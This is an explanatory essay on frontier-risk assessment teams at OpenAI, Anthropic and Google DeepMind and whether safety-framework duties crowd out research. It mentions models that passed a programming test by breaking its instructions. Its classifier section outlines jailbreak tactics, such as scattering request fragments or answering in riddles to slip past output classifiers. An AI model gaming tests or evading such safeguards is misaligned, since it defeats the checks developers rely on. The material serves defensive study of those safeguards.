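# Frontier-risk assessment teams at AI developers: compliance offices or research groups?

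## What frontier-risk assessment teams do, and why their role is disputed

A frontier-risk assessment team at an AI developer tests models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or automated attacks on computer systems, and administers the company's safety framework. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The framework is a published policy that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. The team must judge each important new model before release. People inside and outside the companies disagree about how this duty affects the staff, and in particular whether it leaves them time to study dangers that nobody has yet described.

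METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. Safeguards are measures that reduce the danger from a capable model, such as classifiers that catch dangerous requests, limits on access, monitoring, and security against theft.

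### Three companies

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023, in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit. The company wrote that the team would drive its new framework, "including performing necessary research and monitoring". OpenAI presented the work as scientific from the start, and its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) opens with the complaint that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be". In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described the team's work as identifying, forecasting and quantifying frontier capabilities and catastrophic risks, and listed it beside separate teams for alignment research and for policing the use of its products. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff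 in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

At Anthropic, the staff who run the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework, share this work with the Frontier Red Team, a research group that tests the company's Claude models for dangerous abilities. (Red-teaming a system means deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses.) Under version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in 2026, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold concerned help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in biology by running trials of how much the model helped novices, measuring how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen,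 and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biology research tasks. Running a trial with human novices is closer to a research project than rerunning the benchmark, which is easy to do at the next launch.

Google DeepMind's frontier safety staff follow the company's Frontier Safety Framework, which is built around Critical Capability Levels. To set a level, staff trace the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow each path. This is called threat modelling, and a threat model is a specific account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and what the AI system contributes. Version 3.0 of the framework has levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It also covers harmful manipulation of people, whereas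 OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, so teams with similar job descriptions can test for different things.

### One launch, step by step

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the sequence of a launch most clearly. It is the company's own account of the procedure it intends to follow, and one point in dispute is how faithfully staff can follow it as a release date approaches.

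OpenAI may also be replacing the framework. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite, saying that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It does not appear to have published a replacement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that in September the company was "working on a framework" for the safety of training runs, but that framework may or may not be the announced rewrite. Version 2 still appears to be in use, since CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI used the old scale to rate a model built to find and exploit security flaws.

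Before testing a model, a developer has to choose which dangers to test for. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must have a plausible causal path and be measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy once it happens. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. New means that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. OpenAI puts some dangers that don't meet these criteria on a separate list for further research. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Dangers have to be measurable because a team cannot hold a launch to a threshold it cannot measure, but this requirement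 directs the team's recurring work toward dangers that somebody already understands.

For each danger OpenAI tracks, staff write a threat model and set two thresholds, subject to approval by the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a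 Critical model.

OpenAI requires an assessment of every frontier model it plans to release. It also requires one for agents that substantially advance the frontier (even those for internal use only), changes in how customers can use an existing model (such as permission to fine-tune it), and incremental updates that turn out to be unexpectedly strong. The advisory group decides whether an assessment is needed in doubtful cases.

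Then the team has to draw out everything the model can do, which the field calls elicitation. A model fit for release refuses many dangerous requests, and those refusals would make it look less capable than it is in a test. So staff test a variant that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and inside the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people outside the company may later find better ways to elicit the model's abilities.

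On this variant, the teams run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Most routine evaluations are automated. OpenAI calls these scalable evaluations and gives them "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed the real threshold. In biology, the questions cover the stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. If the scores leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve probing by human experts, an assessment by outsiders, or a laboratory study. OpenAI says it relies on automation because it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. Launch cadence, meaning how often a developer releases models that need a safety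 assessment, had begun to affect how the models were tested.

The team sends its results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The company then makes its determination, a decision on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. The group can find that the model has crossed it, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. No score settles the matter by itself, and the group also weighs factors such as how sound the tests were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, adds that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not show a model has reached it. Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release in 2026, illustrates the process. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that results from the past few days,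 along with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity. It ran more evaluations and, 25 days after the announcement, on 1 September, designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*.

Once a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report listing the ways the release could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. They treat malicious users separately from misaligned models. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model reliably refuses, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only vetted people have access. The advisory group judges whether the safeguards are enough. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, since it can reuse old ones that still fit. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness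 Framework*, praised the clearer structure of version 2 but complained that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The chief executive, or someone he designates, signs off, rather than the testers or the advisory group. The group makes recommendations, but its participation is not required. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The last step is the system card, a report that the developer publishes with the model and that includes its safety test results. OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of testing, the evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks intellectual property or safety requires them. For models covered by the Californian and European rules, it also documents its assessment in a formal model report. For its most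 capable models, it must consider every six months whether that report needs updating.

### Work with a deadline and work without one

Nearly all of this work recurs, and a product release depends on it. The teams also look for threat models that nobody has written down and invent ways to measure them, which has no natural deadline. For example, before anyone could automate a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, someone had to divide the process of making one into stages that a test could cover. When teams publish this kind of work, they often do so in a methods paper, which describes a way of measuring a danger in enough detail for others to use or criticise it. A system card can report a score without that detail.

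OpenAI writes in its governance document that it means the Preparedness Framework to "advance the science" of managing severe risks as well as to reflect its practices. The governance document itself is plainly a legal instrument, and OpenAI's lawyers oversee its revision. Its definition of the harm at issue differs from the framework's and includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Keeping the two documents separate could protect the framework from lawyers' caution, but it could equally give the same staff two sets of definitions to test against.

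One study can sometimes serve both purposes, and the best example is a study of biological uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Developers usually begin with simpler tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several large developers, describes first comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. If that does not settle the matter, developers test the model for the particular skills that experts think a novice lacks and would need to make a weapon. An uplift study goes further by having novices attempt a simulated version of a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

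For a launch, the comparison bears directly on whether a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold, which is worded in terms of help to novices. The match is imperfect because the threshold takes the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so it matters a great deal what the unaided group may use. The same data also test the threat model. If novices with the model write excellent plans but then ruin their cultures at the bench, the people responsible for the launch learn that the model has probably not reached the threshold. A researcher learns that manual skill was the obstacle and that written questions had made the danger look greater than it was. A future model able to watch the bench and correct a novice's technique might then be more dangerous even if its benchmark scores had hardly changed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run uplift studies outside the schedule of their frameworks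 to check their assumptions about where the obstacles lie.

Whether a team gets the second benefit depends on how much time it has. Uplift studies need human participants and take longer than automated tests. If a team cuts a study down to fit a launch, it may still learn whether the model crosses the threshold, but the study may be too small, or its records not detailed enough, to show where participants got stuck.

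### The three positions

Some critics argue that framework duties turn research teams into compliance offices because recurring work with deadlines displaces open-ended research (crowding out). Others argue that the duties produce useful science because a public threshold acts as a forcing function, a goal or deadline that makes a company do work it would otherwise postpone. A third group thinks the teams need stricter compliance because the frameworks leave companies too free to decide what counts as crossing a line and what counts as safe enough. No side defends checklist compliance, which is meeting the letter of a framework's requirements without learning whether the danger has been reduced, but they disagree about what causes it.

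The two sides disagree on four points, each of which evidence could at least partly settle. The first is what the teams publish. If research is losing out, their papers should mostly apply old tests to new models. If launch requirements are prompting research, the papers should include new methods that began as attempts to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The second is how much work launches create, and whether automation and reused safeguards free enough time for anything else. The third is whether the teams missed the dangers that appeared in 2026. A miss could mean that staff had no time to look, or that the company had the information but no rule required it to act, and these problems need nearly opposite remedies. The fourth is reorganisation. Moving researchers away from launch work might protect their time, but it might also cut them off from the unreleased models and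 awkward results that give rise to their research questions.

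## The case that framework duties turn research teams into compliance offices

Each determination has a deadline and someone responsible for making it. In November 2025, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the Frontier Red Team tested the model and reported its findings, a separate team criticised the report, the red team issued a final version, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Developers do not delay a release to get a better account of how a state weapons programme might use a language model.

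The crowding-out argument is that staff spend their time making the determinations the framework requires, work towards its wording, and keep using tests that models have outgrown. Each published report also sets a minimum for the next, and meeting it takes more time. None of this requires laziness or cynicism, so it could happen at a company whose staff care a great deal about safety.

### Routine work and open-ended work

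James March and Herbert Simon described the underlying mechanism in *Organizations* (1958), an early classic of organisation theory. They argued that daily routine drives out planning, and called this a Gresham's law of planning, after the rule that bad money drives out good. People with both well-specified and open-ended tasks tend to do the well-specified ones first, even when time is not especially short. March and Simon also thought that organisations could counteract this by giving open-ended work its own deadlines or its own unit. Their theory therefore predicts crowding out only where the same people do both kinds of work and managers have not set separate deadlines for the open-ended work.

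The best inside account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea of these frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In February 2026, writing in a personal capacity, he warned against policies that demand a huge amount of work for a modest gain in safety. He said much of that work falls to the employees who care most about safety, and that compliance risks taking time from their real priorities. He described this as a risk and did not estimate how many hours had been lost. He was also defending a rewrite of Anthropic's policy that he had been urging for a year, so he had reason to emphasize the old version's burdens.

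Karnofsky's most concrete example is security, where the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its models' weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a model, and especially on limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. He thinks the limits were a pretty good bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have made it more secure in general. If he is right, the policy shifted effort from one kind of safety work to another, but that doesn't show that it displaced research.

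Two of Anthropic's system cards also hint that launches may keep pushing threat modelling aside. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out as clearly as it would like that the model had reached the company's higher biological threshold (help to state weapons programmes). It attributed much of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of the threat model, and said it was prioritising investment there. Three months later, in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it made the same admission in nearly the same words. But three months is a short time for research, and Anthropic partly blamed restrictions on access to information, which more staff time would not remove.

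No company has published figures for how its assessment staff divide their time. The claim that framework duties crowd out research is therefore inferred from a general theory and one insider's warning. It also depends on how much time launches leave for research, which is a separate calculation. A policy that redirects effort can also redirect it usefully. Karnofsky credits the same policy with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

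### The letter of the rule

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing in Britain spread from company finances to public services such as hospitals and universities. Auditors can't inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems for controlling itself, and the organisation learns to produce what auditors can inspect. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The paperwork may stop reflecting the real work, so that the audit reveals little about it, or the audit's standards may shape the real work until people choose tasks for how well they can document them. Critics of framework duties mostly fear the second. A researcher might have to choose between a study that fills a row in the next system card and one that could show the threat model to be wrong, and only skipping the first would cause trouble at the next launch.

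Rae and Provan (2019) make a similar point about workplace safety in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, which distinguishes what an organisation does to manage safety from preventing injuries. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, though they may also prevent injuries. A blog post, *smoke screen safety*, summarises the four kinds of activity they identify. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. The blogger rejects this scheme on the grounds that safety is about helping people tackle risk. At an AI developer, a system card would count as demonstrated safety work and a sign-off procedure as administrative safety work. A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is about the closest equivalent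 to physical safety work.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on the administrative, demonstrated and social kinds of safety work. Many could not say what a task was for, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Some of this might also apply to an AI developer's test staff, but the comparison is limited because a dangerous-capability evaluation, unlike paperwork, is an experiment whose result can surprise the person who runs it.

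Karnofsky wrote that when a requirement seems broadly unreasonable to the people who have to carry it out, they may work intensively to meet its letter and forget its spirit. He gave no example of this at Anthropic, but he described confusion there over the security standard the company was trying to reach. Some staff believed that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders, in which case Anthropic probably met it without the new limits on outgoing data. Such loose wording makes it easy to choose the reading one can satisfy, though Karnofsky does not say that anyone did so.

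The Opus 4.5 card has a better documented example. Under Anthropic's policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the model was unlikely to do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Opus 4.5 came close enough to this threshold to make the judgement awkward. Anthropic decided that it fell short, but promised to write such an argument, called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Anthropic explained that this would keep it in compliance "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

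A critic can reasonably say that compliance had replaced the original question, since Anthropic no longer needed to find out whether a model could do the researcher's job. But the promise went beyond what the policy required, and outsiders probably also learn more from a report on how a model might undermine its developers, and what would stop it, than from a verdict on one threshold. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6's ability to carry out cyberattacks, although the policy set no formal threshold for them. The model scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said it was investing in harder tests.

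### Pressure on determinations

Karnofsky's most serious charge is that, under the old policy, there seemed to be enormous pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. In his account, the pressure arose because a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow its work while competitors carried on. He thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and would bring little public benefit. He also said he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

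In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the same incentive, but they present it as one of Anthropic's own justifications for rewriting the policy, so they don't independently confirm it. So far, a well-placed witness felt the pressure but denies that it changed a result.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 supports his denial. The company applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of the model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Anthropic had made the more burdensome choice on uncertain evidence, but that choice required safeguards it could build. The pressure Karnofsky describes came from thresholds that would have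 required a pause, and a company willing to add safeguards may still resist pausing.

Outsiders can look for signs of pressure in how a company sets and revises the scores it considers alarming. In one Anthropic trial, experts with doctorates wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model and some with only the internet. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two results it would treat as an important warning: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, and fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. The group with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the model narrowly missed the first threshold and missed the second by a little more.

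For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the mark for critical failures to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to set off the warning, and its description of the threshold no longer mentions the score ratio. It said it had consulted experts and that the new mark better reflected the obstacles people face in physically carrying out a complex protocol. This explanation is plausible, because Anthropic had already called the old marks highly conservative in the Opus 4.5 card, on the grounds that even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. The change also didn't affect the result on failures, since the group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 and would have missed the old mark too. Still, Anthropic moved the mark after a near miss, and the published record doesn't show whether it was responding to pressure or learning from its data.

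### Tests that no longer settle the question

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, reviewed evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to distinguish between models. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. It did not explain how it knew the models had not already passed that point, or what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison.

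Anthropic did publish many thresholds, but Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd. One applied to a test of 33 questions about biological weapons, in which the model's score stood in for that of a novice with AI help. The threshold for concern was matching or exceeding experts on more than 80% of the questions. Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33, which Anthropic reported as well below the threshold. Most people would worry if novices could outperform experts on half of such questions.

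He also gave an example of a test that Anthropic kept using after it had stopped trusting it. When assessing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, the public biology benchmark, was saturated and could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold. In the next card, it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold, without mentioning the earlier verdict. A model had to match humans on all four parts of the test to reach that threshold. Opus 4 matched them on three parts but fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting figures. In November, Opus 4.5 was still below the threshold because of the same part.

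Anthropic has been franker about other tests. It described several as saturated in the Claude 4 card, and by Opus 4.6 it had stopped relying on most of its automated tests of AI research ability. It still reported the scores "for completeness" but said it would probably discontinue the tests. Outsiders can therefore see directly that old tests persist. How much effort this wastes is harder to judge, because an automated test is easy to rerun and even a saturated one allows some comparison between models. Besides rerunning old tests, Anthropic ran a trial for Opus 4.6 in which twenty molecular biologists each spent up to 20 hours designing novel biological workflows. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those without it, but expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

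Even a fresh test is limited evidence of safety, because its result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and several attempts, it exploited all of them. Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the companies' reports. DeepMind's model scored about 0.15 on the company's one test of AI research ability, but about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated the result to allow several attempts.

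Compliance duties may not explain these weaknesses. Poor elicitation could come from lack of time, which would fit the argument, but Barnett and Thiergart think that no amount of extra testing would establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The argument is less able to explain why companies don't say how they interpret their results or what would change their minds. Stein-Perlman thinks this should be easy. If so, companies more likely leave it out because nobody requires it than because their teams are overworked. The duty to report also makes the criticism possible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, finds that some areas of reporting remain limited, but credits published results with letting outsiders scrutinise the methods and so advance the science of evaluation.

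### Asking the staff instead

Anthropic came to rely more on staff surveys as its automated tests became less able to settle whether a new model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. When it asked some of its technical staff about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, all of them said the model could not, but their answers only supplemented the tests, most of which the model failed by a wide margin. None of the seven researchers asked about Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought it could do the job. By November, Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic had planned to rule out the capability easily, including 0.604 against a limit of 0.6 on one set of research tasks. Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of eighteen heavy users, none of whom believed that the model could replace such a researcher.

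For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic asked sixteen staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who gave the more alarming answers, some of which seemed inconsistent with their other responses. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or rated the model lower on reflection. Its final count was none out of sixteen. Anthropic acknowledged that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

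The most detailed criticism came two months later in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as under 50%, so someone who saw a 40% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw none. Anthropic had told respondents that the survey would help rule the threshold in or out, and the heading of the key table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". It had also followed up only with people whose answers pointed to danger. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, so the claim of none out of sixteen was inaccurate.

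METR also doubted that the survey measured the right thing, because progress could speed up dangerously without any model fully replacing a researcher, for instance if AI systems ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

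In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had also agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing level of safeguards, but he thought the system for deciding this had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

On the compliance-office reading, Anthropic needed a verdict by the launch, so it used a survey, which takes days. A convincing test of week-long research tasks would take much longer to build, and Anthropic said only that it might build one. This account of the company's motives is an inference, and Anthropic gave a different reason. It thought that asking people how a model performs in their real work might be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks, and it widened the sample beyond heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. That is a sensible research idea, but the survey looks hurried, since an extra answer option for very low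 probabilities would have been easy to add. Anthropic did publish the original split of eleven, three and two, and outsiders would have had much less to criticise without it.

### Each report as a minimum for the next

Anthropic wrote the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 because it had promised to in the previous model's card. Karnofsky describes the same effect on a smaller scale. When colleagues consider changing the safety classifiers, someone often points out that they would have to explain the change in the next update of the company's report on those safeguards. He likes this because it discourages, but doesn't forbid, changes that add risk. But a team that must explain every omission will also find it hard to shorten a report. New laws in California, New York and the European Union add more reporting duties.

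Anthropic's system cards have grown. The section on autonomy tests begins on page 105 of the Claude 4 card, page 132 of the Opus 4.5 card and page 182 of the Opus 4.6 card. But page numbers are a crude guide to effort. Some of the length comes from general performance results, which Anthropic began including again with Opus 4.5, and it largely reused its descriptions of those tests in the next card.

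The minimum can also fall. Anthropic dropped two versions of a programming test from the Opus 4.5 card because recent models scored highly by breaking the test's instructions. It has since shortened its reasoning too, by comparing new models with earlier ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic based its overall conclusion on the model not advancing beyond the company's most capable existing model. In July 2026 it likewise judged Claude Opus 5 partly by comparison with Claude Mythos 5, adding that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Such comparisons may save staff much work, but any mistake in assessing the earlier model carries over to the new model's assessment.

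## The case that framework duties produce useful science

Defenders of framework duties can accept that determinations take up a great deal of staff time. They claim that determinations are also good research problems, and that staff who had to work on them learned things they would not otherwise have looked for. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where the company's policy led to a defence against jailbreaks and a written argument that the defence was good enough.

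### Why a determination can be a good research problem

Somebody has to decide whether a particular model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make a weapon, so an assessment team has to specify which people, which weapon, how many weeks of help, and what the same people could have done with a search engine. Academics who study language models and biology may choose to specify these things too, but they can also stop after showing that a model answers virology questions well.

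The team also has access that outsiders lack. It can study a model before release, use a version that rarely refuses, read the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer), and test a safeguard on real customer traffic. Someone is also waiting for its results and will act on them.

Donald Stokes, a former adviser to the US National Science Foundation, made the general version of this argument in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). Dudley (2013) describes it as the first clear alternative to the linear model associated with Vannevar Bush, in which basic research is followed by applied research, development and production. Stokes asked separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it seeks practical use. Niels Bohr sought understanding in his physics, Thomas Edison sought practical use in his inventions, and Louis Pasteur sought both. According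 to *Speaking Frankly*, a post on the chemistry blog The Sceptical Chymist, every study Pasteur undertook had a practical purpose, yet together they gave rise to microbiology.

Pasteur's career shows that practical work can produce basic knowledge, but not how often it does. The comparison with Pasteur is also flattering. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, notes that learning scientists often cite Stokes to suggest that most of their field's work sits, or should sit, alongside Pasteur's. AI developers could say the same of any evaluation they run. But a team that adds a score to a system card without learning why the model got that score is at best doing applied work like Edison's. Framework duties produce useful science only if staff learn something from them that is still useful after the launch.

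### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's policy required its researchers to solve a hard problem. Once a model reached the lower of the two weapons thresholds, or Anthropic could no longer rule this out, the company had to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. These had to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. When Anthropic made this commitment, jailbreaks that worked across a whole subject were widely available, and almost anyone could use them.

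Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) state in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers* that they did the work as part of the policy's commitments. They used the threat model to decide what to defend against. A novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable answers, because he can't check them, and detailed help with nearly every step. The researchers therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to give detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field.

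Their defence adds two language models as classifiers, one that reads what the user sends and one that reads what the main model writes. The researchers begin with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and block. The rules might permit recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. A model without safety training then writes many questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase these, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the results and a stock of harmless examples. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new training data.

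For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the paper, reports that 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The new version used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

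The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by the choice of target, writing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Participants did extract some harmful information. Under the threat model, this matters less because a few answers won't get a novice through a long and difficult process. If a few answers are enough, the main result is much less reassuring.

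A week-long public challenge in February 2025 went less well. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which is help a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have patched them.

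Further attacks exposed two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Some attackers scattered fragments of a harmful request through a harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in riddles or with substituted words, which looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer. The researchers built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate, though two is a small number to base a rate on.

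The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so the researchers then worked on reducing that. In their final system, a first check that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more thorough second check. The first check is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the main model has already computed. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the question-and-answer classifier the researchers had started from, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

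After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Nobody had found one in an intermediate version's paid trial either, but experts working outside the reward programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system's result is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

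Most of this is engineering, but Cunningham and colleagues also learned things that other developers could use. They found that two jailbreaks that disguise requests cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers may end up with a much worse assistant. They also found that probes seem to pick up signals that separate classifiers miss, and that the two work better together. Outsiders could hardly have done the same work on Claude, because it required access to the model's activations and Anthropic's customer traffic.

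### The safeguards report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards in May 2025, and its policy required it to show that they were adequate. It published a redacted version of its argument as the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Staff first had to decide what "robust" meant. They thought nobody could put a well-grounded number on the risk, so they chose a qualitative standard that required them to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make a weapon and put significant obstacles in place.

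The argument assumes that the attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and that he wants the kind of weapon the classifiers cover. Staff then considered seven ways he might get help, including finding a jailbreak himself, buying one, abusing a trusted customer's access, and stealing the model's weights. They thought the most likely was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online. They expected a highly effective one to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

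That estimate depends partly on how fast staff can repair the classifiers. Anthropic had tested this with about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. It trained a new classifier on variations of the first half, then tried the second half on it. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, and making the new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes. But the rate of false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

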